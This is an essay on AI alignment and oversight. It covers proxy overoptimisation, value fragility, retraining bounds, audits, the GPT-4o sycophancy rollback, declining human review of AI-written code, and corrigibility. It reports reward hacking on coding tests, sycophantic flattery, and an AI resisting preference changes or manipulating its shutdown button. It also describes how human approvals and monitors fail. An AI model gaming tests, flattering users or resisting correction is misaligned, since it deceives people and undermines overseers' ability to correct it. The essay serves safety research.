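Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, then had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best gold score each proxy reached closely followed √log M, even when random noise had reversed a third of the judgements. The 500-fold increase in M raised √log M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth.

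A developer who optimises harder every year may therefore optimise more than the feedback can support, even while collecting much more of it. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold score to pick the best stopping point for each proxy, but developers have no such score for real people's wishes. The researchers chose among existing answers without retraining the language model and used no human judgements, so their experiment does not measure how much overoptimisation commercial training produces today.

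Current models do exploit their measures, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. METR found, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited loopholes in coding tests. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most known cases have been harmless and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective, but argues that this will not hold for much more capable systems.

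### When the measure leaves something out

In the detergent example, even the worst errors left the household no worse off than if it had bought a random pack. But a proxy that omits something people care about can leave them worse off than when they started. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a world where people value several attributes and the resources for producing them are limited. The designer gives an AI a proxy that increases with some of these attributes and ignores the rest. The AI can always raise its score by moving resources from an ignored attribute to one the proxy counts, so if it settles on a final state, every ignored attribute will be at its minimum.

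Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, which uses up the whole limit (1 + 1 + 49 + 49). The total value is 16. As the AI shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises until all four attributes equal 5, where it reaches 20. It then falls to about 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. The proxy score rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1, so a designer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

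Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give exact conditions under which this happens with every incomplete proxy. One is that any sufficiently large change to the world must be impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if attributes contribute separately to value and each adds less value for the resources it takes as people get more of it. The other is that an omitted attribute can fall so low that the loss outweighs the gains.

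The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among all those people would find acceptable. The AI can still raise the score by slightly reducing an omitted attribute to increase a measured one, so the state with the highest proxy score overall must be unacceptable. This argument works for any standard of acceptability, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The theorem does not specify how long the decline takes, and the second condition often fails in practice. If the assistant's proxy left out how well a detergent cleans, the household would still return a pack that did not clean at all. Returns therefore limit how far quality can fall, but a community's well-being has no such obvious limit.

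Updating the proxy can prevent the decline. In a second version of the model, a person reviews the state of the world at regular intervals and can replace the proxy or switch the AI off. The outcome is guaranteed to improve for a while if the AI never wastes resources, changes the world slowly relative to the time between reviews, and always has a proxy made up of the attributes whose increase would currently add the most value for the resources required. In the recommendation example, those are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5. A designer who knew this would stop the AI there, with a total of 20.

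If the AI might waste resources, however, the only plan safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The designer also has to know how much each attribute matters at the time, including those missing from the proxy, often because nobody could measure them. A person who can't measure well-being may realise too late that it has become the attribute that matters most.

### Whether a small omission ruins the outcome

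Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gave the best-known statement of the pessimistic view in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that a future not shaped by detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". Human value has many parts, and on this view designers who got all but one of them right could still produce a future that people would find pointless.

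*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) disputes the step from a small difference in goals to a catastrophe, on the grounds that people differ from one another too. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values lead to importantly different outcomes under extreme optimization, and points out that the theoretical arguments could apply just as easily to differences between two humans. Anyone who accepts them should therefore worry about a kind neighbour with unlimited power almost as much as about a slightly misaligned machine. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) replies that existing work answers Grace's points, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them.

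Much of this disagreement is about how hard the AI optimises. In the recommendation example, the same omission produces a gain of 4 if optimisation stops halfway and a loss of about 2 if it continues to the end. Both sides could accept those numbers and still disagree about which part of the curve a real system would reach.

Even a small flaw can matter at the far end of that curve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that matches true reward everywhere except at one intermediate step, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points, but after reaching it the agent must spend 99 steps earning nothing before it can try again. Pursuing the goal earns about 1 point per step. Waiting at the intermediate step earns 5 proxy points per step but no true reward, so an agent that maximises the proxy never reaches the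 goal, and a weaker agent that had not discovered this strategy might earn more true reward.

Marklund and colleagues extend this kind of result to very capable systems. They give conditions under which an AI that fully optimises almost any fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, an agent that changed an energy grid's software at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces something valuable.

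In the situations they have in mind, however, the vast majority of outcomes are worth close to nothing, and optimising an arbitrary objective leads to one of them. Someone who doubts that value is fragile would probably dispute this description before the mathematics. The description seems more plausible for an AI that can rearrange the world at will than for one that chooses among goods already on sale.

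The dispute is also about whether the omitted goods compete with the measured ones for the same resources. If making content more engaging also made the community happier, leaving well-being out of the proxy would do little harm. A reply to *On the fragility of values* makes this point with carbon dioxide, which the modern world produces in large quantities although nobody is trying to maximise it. The post itself distinguishes leaving something out from adding something extra. It argues that completely defined values are fairly robust, so an AI that maximised both human values and some other goal could still create a good world. An assistant that wanted everything the household wanted and also liked attractive packaging would buy good products in attractive boxes. But if nobody had told the assistant about allergies, it might eventually buy peanuts for a child who could not eat them.

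The third disagreement is about revising the goal. The theorems of Marklund and colleagues apply to a fixed objective, and the worst result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell disappears when people update the proxy often enough and know what to put in it. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore strongest for a system that optimises a fixed, incomplete goal very hard, when the missing good depends on resources the system would use. An approximately aligned assistant that stops after comparing 100 detergents, and can learn about the allergy, is very different from such a system. Grace's view looks much more defensible for that assistant, but competition between developers might push their systems towards harder optimisation.

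### Firms and markets that keep whatever scores well

Selection can also act on the assistants themselves. Suppose a developer creates 100 versions, all trying to serve the household. By chance, some are slightly too willing to spend and others slightly too reluctant. Their leans average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 cents per purchase. The developer releases the version that completes the most sales. A version that is more willing to spend finds an acceptable offer more often, so sales have a correlation of 0.4 with the lean towards spending. The released version then has an expected lean of

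2.51 × 0.4 × 2 cents = 2 cents per purchase.

This is the bias in the original purchasing example, and nobody intended it. If the developer made 100 new variations on the winner and repeated the process, ten rounds would produce a bias of 20 cents, as long as the correlation lasted. The correlation should weaken as households notice the overspending and leave. Sales also depend partly on quality, so the same process may give households a better assistant that overspends slightly.

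The same selection can happen without any single company running such a test. A hundred companies could each release one version, and then the companies with the most sales would grow and the rest would copy them. The random leans of separately developed assistants would partly cancel in the national total, but if every company selects by sales, the surviving assistants will tend to lean in the same direction.

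Paul Christiano described a much larger version of this process in part one of *What failure looks like* (2019). He expects machine learning to make people better at getting what they can measure, which could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises his reasoning: easily measured goals are already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens this difference far more than human institutions do, so people optimise those goals well past the point where doing so gets them what they want. Its author raises three objections, considers none decisive, and doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about. The argument depends heavily on the comparison with human institutions, because firms pursued sales figures long before they had AI.

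In the comments on the post, Christiano explains how such a failure could escape notice. Developers could train systems to take actions whose results people would approve of if they watched them on video. He thinks this would probably prevent obvious failures such as killing people. But the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and the facts needed to see the problem would be too complicated for humans to understand.

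Christiano was describing what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, and he said his median expectation was that they would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. His story is therefore not a forecast for nearly aligned systems. But the selection mechanism can operate even when systems are not badly aligned, as it did with 100 assistants that were all trying to help.

The researcher Carl Shulman replied that the middle ground would not last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse such harms, they would go on to lose nearly all control.

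Shulman's hopeful case is easiest to believe when the fault is visible and the people who can fix it want to, as when OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. It is harder to believe when an assistant overspends by 2 cents, because the household won't notice the loss in its receipts, while the developer can see the extra sales.

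## What oversight and retraining can correct

A developer who learns that the purchasing assistant overspends can retrain it, but the assistant keeps buying in the meantime. In 2021 Christiano worked out how much harm such delays could do in a low-stakes setting, where any small set of decisions matters little. His answer is encouraging, but it assumes that overseers can tell good decisions from bad ones.

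### Christiano's low-stakes bound

Christiano considers an AI that makes a series of T decisions. The stake of one decision, ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the largest difference a single choice can make to the outcome if the AI acts well from then on. The retraining delay, k, is the number of decisions that pass before training on the present one can change the AI's behaviour. The target is for the AI's total result to fall short of an aligned model's by no more than the order of

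ρk√T,

which leaves out a constant factor.

If we ignore that constant and take ρ = 1 and k = 10, the bound allows a total loss of 1,000 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. After a million decisions it allows 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The total grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss shrinks towards zero.

The argument starts from an imaginary run in which an aligned model makes every decision. We then replace its choices with the AI's, one at a time, from first to last. Each replacement adds at most ρ to the shortfall, and together the replacements account for all of it. If the developer knows how much each choice adds, training can reduce the total.

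The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the model slightly after each example in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that example. Very small adjustments leave old mistakes in place for a long time, while large ones let the latest example change the model too much. If the adjustments over T examples are proportional to 1/√T, the total loss from each of these problems is of the order of √T.

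The proof covers only convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. Neural network losses have far more complicated shapes, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly when training can easily find a good model, and the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this. The bound is therefore a reasonable conjecture for real systems.

If it holds, developers do not have to foresee every situation. When a new kind of product appears, the assistant may choose badly until it has trained on some examples, but in a low-stakes setting those early mistakes do little harm. Overseers do not have to judge every decision either. Christiano pointed out in a forum discussion that judging a random fraction of decisions preserves the form of the bound and multiplies the loss by the inverse of that fraction. If overseers judged one decision in 100,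 the average loss in the example would take 10 billion decisions, instead of a million, to fall to 0.01.

The delay is a bigger problem for a popular system, because k counts decisions. If an assistant makes 10 billion purchases a year and its developer retrains it monthly, it makes more than 800 million purchases between versions. Treating each month's purchases as one large decision reduces k to 1, but ρ then becomes the largest possible loss in a month. After 100 months, the bound would still allow an average monthly loss of a tenth of that amount. The bound is only an upper limit, so a real assistant might learn much faster.

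Christiano's low-stakes assumption rules out decisions that could do serious, irreversible harm before retraining took effect, such as an AI quickly corrupting its own training or seizing resources from people. He did not think low stakes made a situation safe. Even if safeguards meant that every large change took thousands of small steps, he argued, things could gradually deteriorate if people did not understand what the AI was doing.

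### When overseers reward the wrong thing

The bound requires a perfect objective, meaning the developer can work out how much better or worse each choice was than the alternatives. Christiano accepts that nobody can do this exactly, since the best decision may depend on facts that emerge only years later. He settles for an AI that, as far as anyone could expect at the time, would do as well as an aligned model.

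His bound has no term for a lasting mistake in what overseers reward. The following extension adds one and is not part of his argument. Suppose that the choices overseers reward are on average worse than the right ones by an amount β (beta). Retraining brings the AI closer to what they reward, so it cannot remove this error, and the total loss becomes roughly

ρk√T + βT.

With ρ = 1, k = 10 and β = 0.01, the two terms compare as follows.

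| Decisions | Loss while learning | Loss from the wrong reward | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1 million | 0.011 |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 100 million | 0.0101 |

The second term exceeds the first from a million decisions onward, just as the bias in the assistant's purchases eventually exceeded the noise. After that, retraining achieves little, and the average loss never falls below 0.01. Halving β delays the crossover to 4 million decisions but does not prevent it.

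Suppose overseers grade the purchasing assistant by customer ratings, and the ratings are highest when it overpays by 2 cents. Retraining would improve an assistant that overpaid by 10 cents, but it would also teach an assistant with no bias to overpay by 2 cents.

Assuming a fixed β may overstate the loss, because overseers can learn too. If they halved β after every million decisions, the total loss from the wrong reward would never exceed 20,000. But the feedback described earlier could make β grow as people's judgements adapt to the assistant's choices, in which case a fixed β would understate the loss. The outcome depends on whether anyone finds the error in the reward.

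### Decisions whose effects do not simply add up

In a forum discussion of Christiano's wider approach, a critic objected that the value of an AI's behaviour may not be the sum of the values of its individual decisions. One wrong character can crash a program, but a second one then does no further harm. If two copies of an AI have to choose the same meeting place, whether one copy's choice is good depends on what the other chooses. In both cases, average performance on separate decisions would be a poor guide to the value of the AI's behaviour.

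Christiano replied that overseers could judge each choice by the difference it makes, and penalise the first mistake according to the consequences they expect. He gave a similar example, in which someone must get three things right to win a prize. Someone with none right gains nothing immediately by getting one right, so training that rewarded only immediate gains could get stuck.

The 2021 definition handles part of this problem. It values each choice as if the AI acted well afterwards, so it attributes all the harm from the crash to the first wrong character. Likewise, it attributes the value of the prize to the first step towards it. But the stakes of typing one character are then as high as those of a crash, so they may no longer be low.

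The overseer also has to see how one choice contributes to a distant result. If every household's assistant slightly favoured the same large retailer, the smaller shops might close. An overseer who graded purchases one at a time would find nothing wrong, because no single purchase closes a shop. A correct objective would account for each purchase's small contribution to the risk, but somebody would first have to suspect that the risk existed.

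### How large an audit has to be

Some biases are easy to find. In the purchasing example, with its 2-cent bias and $2 scatter, an auditor who averages the overpayments on n purchases can estimate the bias with a standard error of $2/√n. With 40,000 purchases the standard error is 1 cent, so the bias is two standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for treating a result as more than chance.

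The estimate could still fall below that threshold by chance about half the time. The auditor would need about 105,000 purchases for a 90% chance of detecting the bias. Either sample is a tiny part of the 10 billion purchases that households make in a year. If each check took ten minutes, 40,000 checks would take about four person-years, which would cost little compared with an annual loss of $200 million.

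The sample an audit needs depends on the size of the bias and the scatter, and hardly at all on the number of purchases in the country. A larger market therefore makes an audit more worthwhile without making it more expensive. Halving the bias to 1 cent, however, would quadruple the number of checks. The sample also has to be random, because checking only detergent purchases would measure the bias only for detergent.

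The calculation assumes that the auditor knows what each household should have paid. Suppose the auditor's idea of a fair price is also 2 cents too high, perhaps because it comes from a model trained on the same sales records. The assistant and the auditor then agree on average, so the measured bias is zero. Checking all 10 billion purchases would only confirm the zero more precisely. If the developer used the same auditor to train the assistant, those 2 cents would be the β that retraining cannot remove.

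A second auditor with a different standard would reveal that something was wrong, even if neither standard was perfect. Households could also shop for themselves on randomly chosen occasions, which would provide the missing comparison directly but take up some of the time they had hoped to save.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a shared bias of this kind when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

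OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift.

Before launch, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

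A larger A/B test would probably not have changed the decision. The test relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped train the model, so adding users would have given a more precise measure of their approval without revealing that approval was a poor guide. The expert testers came closer to finding the fault because they applied a different standard.

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night, about three days after the rollout began, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the full reversal came after about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's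 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even this short delay must have affected a great many conversations.

OpenAI could act quickly because users noticed the fault within a weekend and it had an earlier model to restore. Neither would help much with a subtler bias that had been present for several versions. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. It called the restored version more balanced, but that does not establish how much flattery remained.

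Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests and said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when the measurements looked good. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns, but giving weight to testers' unease is more useful for faults that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should discourage flattery that people tire of but might encourage habits they come to like.

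### Whether human review keeps pace

As AI produces more work, people must either review more or leave more unreviewed. The best evidence comes from software, because companies keep records of code review and AI already writes much of their code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The company reached the goal ten months later, when it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

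The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its level then. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The figures imply that the number of pull requests with a reviewer's comment rose by about two-thirds. But the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, because the total more than tripled and the unreviewed share nearly tripled.

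He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly dropped. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the reviews that disappeared had caught few problems. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending for the tools, so other companies may see smaller changes.

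Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in public software projects on GitHub received no review at all. AI agents did much of the reviewing, and people often took part by steering the agent instead of assessing the code themselves. Human review of AI-written code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. At their company, He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval and merging.

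How much a falling share of decisions reviewed matters depends on the purpose of the review. An auditor estimating the assistant's average bias needs a fixed number of careful checks, so the share can fall as the number of purchases grows, but a team that wants to keep every dangerous change out of its software has to review nearly all of them. The usual code reviews are poorly suited to estimating bias because reviewers rarely pick changes at random, and an approval without comment gives little information about how closely anyone looked.

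### What people approve

Some AI agents ask the user to approve each action before they take it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. This figure alone does not prove that people approve requests unread, since most are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command.

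Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

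The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than ordinary users. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to let the classifier replace most permission requests. Still, the refusal rate late in a session was only 5%, so repeated approval looks like a weak safeguard even if the true rate is several times higher.

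Using both checks would have stopped few more dangerous commands than using the classifier alone. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, people refused only 6, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. The dangerous commands that the classifier missed seem to have looked safe to people too.

Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But interruptions became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic takes this as evidence that experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

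Interrupting Claude is a sensible way to supervise work whose faults are visible. In about a third of the interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in another 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A household might interrupt the kitchen assistant for similar reasons, such as an order for the wrong sink, but it would have no reason to interrupt if the assistant chose the more expensive of two suitable cabinets. Anthropic's classifier would not block that choice either, because it is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

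### Whether people keep the skill to check

Reviewers need to know what a good decision looks like, and they learn this partly by making such decisions themselves. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who had asked did worse once the help was gone. Their assisted scores also overestimated how well they would do alone, so an employer who judged reviewers by their assisted work might overestimate how many errors they would catch unaided.

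Wu and colleagues made help cheaper for some participants, who then asked for it more often. But participants still chose whether to ask, and those who asked may have been less interested in learning. Experiments that assign access to AI at random avoid part of this problem, and their results are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several:

- Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17% lower on a later quiz.
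- In trials with 1,222 participants altogether, AI assistance improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. That is enough to move an average person to about the 34th percentile.
- Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later.

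How people used the AI seems to explain much of the difference. Those who asked for explanations or hints tended to keep or improve their skills, while those who asked for finished answers tended to do worse. But people generally chose how to use it, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised results.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar division among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those who had qualified for elite competitions. The study was observational, so it cannot establish that AI caused the slower improvement.

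These results mostly concern people who are still learning, and they don't settle whether experienced reviewers lose a skill they already have. The longer-term risk is that too few people acquire it. People may become better judges of cabinets if they ask the kitchen assistant to explain its choices, but they get no practice if they only accept the finished order. Approvals without comment, which roughly doubled for the typical reviewer at He and colleagues' company, look more like accepting the finished order.

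### An economic model of alignment drift

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put limited review and declining skill into one model. They treat alignment, τ (tau), as a quantity between 0 and 1 that changes over time:

rate of change of τ = Φ + τ₀(A + K) − ηΔm.

Φ (phi) is the effect of human work on safety. The second term is the alignment that AI picks up from human data, where A is public knowledge and K is companies' private data, such as experts' corrections. Δm, the "measurability gap", is the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify. η (eta) determines how quickly this gap makes agents drift from what people intend.

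Suppose, for illustration, that the two positive terms add up to 0.03 a year and that η is 0.1. Alignment then stays constant with a gap of 0.3, but with a gap of 0.5 it falls by 0.02 a year, from 0.95 to 0.75 over a decade. Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting harm by the amount of agents' work that is misaligned and unverified. If people verified 80% of the work throughout that decade, that amount would rise from 1% of the total to 5%.

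This is accumulation if the gap stays constant, and compounding if automation also widens the gap, as Catalini and colleagues expect. In their model, expertise comes from education and practice and decays over time. If education and practice matter equally, halving practice eventually lowers expertise by 29%. The cost of verifying a task is inversely proportional to expertise, so it rises by 41%. People then verify less, and alignment falls faster. Practice in realistic simulations could replace the routine work from which beginners used to learn.

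The equation does not by itself predict a decline. If the gap is a share of all tasks, it cannot exceed 1, while the stock of human knowledge can keep growing until the positive terms outweigh the drift. Catalini et al. reply, in effect, that training on AI-generated data dilutes the alignment inherited from people. Which effect is larger depends on the parameter values, and they introduce the equation without estimating η or τ₀. Measuring either would require a way to measure τ. The records in He et al. show how much code people check, which is relevant to the gap, but not how far the unchecked code departs from what the company wanted.

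Catalini and colleagues are especially worried about AI systems that check other AI systems. Such checks are cheap, so firms will be tempted to use them instead of human experts. But a checker with the same architecture as the system it checks will tend to have the same blind spots. They model this by multiplying η by a penalty, κ (kappa), which they assume is much greater than 1, again without an estimate.

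Whether AI checking speeds up the drift depends on which gap belongs in the equation. If it is the gap left after the AI checks, and those checks reduce it from 0.5 to 0.05, a penalty of 5 would still halve the drift term, and only a penalty above 10 would increase it. If only human verification counts and the gap stays at 0.5, any penalty above 1 would increase the drift term.

Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, which suggests that the penalty is real. But Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, so replacing tired people with an AI checker can improve verification. That result may not extend to errors like a slightly high price, which are less clearly wrong than a command that deletes a database. Developers could estimate the penalty by planting known errors in an AI's work and counting how many get past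 human and AI reviewers. This would work for an overpayment of 2 cents only if the people planting it knew the right price.

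## Whether an approximately aligned AI would help correct itself

So far, people or other models working for them have had to find the assistant's faults. An AI that is roughly trying to help might do part of this work itself. If the purchasing assistant is trying to buy what the household would have bought, it should also be trying to find out when it has failed. Unlike an auditor, it is present at every purchase.

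A corrigible AI helps its principals notice its faults, correct them and retrain it, instead of resisting. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) claims that a sufficiently corrigible AI will tend to become more corrigible and better aligned over time. Christiano describes this as a broad basin of attraction, meaning a wide range of starting points from which the AI moves towards better alignment.

His reasoning starts from what an AI would want its successors to be like. Most agents would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so an AI with a distorted version of its principal's preferences would pass the distortion on. A corrigible AI would prefer successors that share its principal's preferences. It may know those only roughly, but it does know that the principal would want the rough version to get better. Developers would then need to get only close enough, and small errors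 would shrink instead of building up. The argument depends on four premises:

- The AI wants its principal to learn of the divergence.
- It can detect the divergence.
- Correction moves it closer to what the principal wants.
- The wish to be corrected does not itself erode.

Christiano called his post "rambling" and did not expect it to convince everyone. In 2018 comments on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility*, he agreed that nobody had yet defined the concept precisely and said he knew of no training method that would ensure corrigibility.

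### Whether the AI wants its faults found

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think that a capable AI will usually want to avoid being corrected. In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody changes it. A person who objects to murder would refuse a pill that made murder enjoyable, because taking it would lead to more murders. Similarly, an AI with a slightly wrong goal would judge a correction by that goal and conclude that the correction would make things worse.

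Researchers have tried to design an AI that accepts correction. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints Yudkowsky and Soares's account of the simplest version, an AI with a button that switches it from one goal to another. Before anyone presses the button, the AI should follow instructions, and afterwards it should shut down cleanly. If it cares only about following instructions, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If it scores each outcome by whichever goal is in force, it will try to get the button pressed or keep it unpressed, depending on which goal is easier to satisfy.

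Developers could try scaling the scores for carrying on and shutting down so that the AI expects, say, 10 points either way. If a project then goes badly and the AI expects only 6 points from carrying on, shutting down still scores 10, so the AI has a reason to get the button pressed, if necessary by frightening the user. Yudkowsky and Soares report that mathematicians at several workshops found no good solution, but add that the world has put very little effort into the problem.

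Christiano answers that the AI need not pursue a distant outcome. An "act-based" agent instead considers what its overseer would prefer it to do now. The overseer prefers that it switch off when told to and not mislead people, so it acts accordingly. It does not need an accurate picture of everything the overseer values, because these preferences are easy to predict. Christiano agrees that an AI that accepted correction only as a means to long-term goals would be fragile, since a slight difference in those goals could make it an adversary.

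An AI whose aims differ only slightly from its user's has only a slight reason to resist correction. If the purchasing assistant places some value on the extra 2 cents per purchase, it would lose $2 a year of something it likes when one household corrected it. An assistant that also disliked deceiving people would probably report the bias anyway. An AI that maximised a single quantity would have nothing to weigh against it, so it would act on any difference, however small. Much of the dispute is about which of these descriptions will fit very capable systems. Current evidence is mixed. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences, but one result from an older model cannot establish how common such resistance is.

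*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) disputes that corrigibility must conflict with performance. It describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version that performs as well. The agent predicts the reward it would receive if it could prevent an update without penalty. If the agent receives that predicted reward when the update goes ahead, it gains nothing by preventing the update. However, this definition of corrigibility is narrower than Christiano's, because the agent accepts the changes people request but has no particular reason to tell them which changes to request.

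The researcher Max Harms would make corrigibility the AI's only goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, he argues that other approaches tend to treat corrigibility as a limit on some further aim, such as making the world good, and that this aim gives the AI something to protect and therefore a reason to resist correction. Developers would train for corrigibility by rewarding behaviour such as being willing to shut down or give up power. Harms also doubts that an AI trained to satisfy people's immediate preferences would become corrigible without specific training for it.

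Harms's proposal answers the argument about goal protection better than a shutdown rule attached to some other goal does. But it is more vulnerable to another objection from Yudkowsky and Soares, that an AI trained to be corrigible may learn only behaviour that looks corrigible in training. Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal, so nobody knows how serious this problem would be.

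### Asking an agreeable assistant whether it is too agreeable

Even an AI that wants its faults found may fail to find them. Suppose an assistant is slightly too agreeable and a user asks whether it is. The agreeable answer is yes if the user sounds worried, and no if the user says it has always been honest. Say the assistant admits the fault in 70% of conversations with worried users and 30% of conversations with confident ones. Either answer alone is weak evidence, because it follows what the user seems to expect. The gap of 40 percentage points is good evidence of the fault, but a user who asks only once won't see it.

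The assistant could still help by warning the user not to rely on its answer and suggesting a test, such as submitting the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. This is the most favourable case for Christiano's argument, because the assistant needs to know only that it may have a fault and that the user would want to find it. But an assistant that is too agreeable may suggest the test mainly to users who seem to want one, and those users already suspect a problem.

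Whether an AI can help correct its own error also depends on whether the fault lies in what it reports or in how it judges. Suppose an essay deserves 6 out of 10. One assistant privately judges it a 6 but tells the user 8, because users like praise. Another has learned from user ratings that essays like this one are 8s, so it sincerely reports an 8. The first assistant knows about its error and could report it. The second will find no error however honestly it checks, because it checks its answer against the same inflated standard it used to judge the essay. Asking it to think longer or be more candid would not help.

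Many faults probably combine errors the assistant can recognise with errors it can't. If an essay deserves a 6 and an assistant judges it a 7 but says 8, training it to say what it thinks removes one point of the error and leaves the other. The assistant would then report no fault in its grading, and a developer who relied on its reports would conclude that the fault was gone. Similarly, the purchasing assistant might report an urge to close the sale quickly but not a mistaken idea of a fair price. Finding such a mistake takes evidence from outside the assistant's own judgement.

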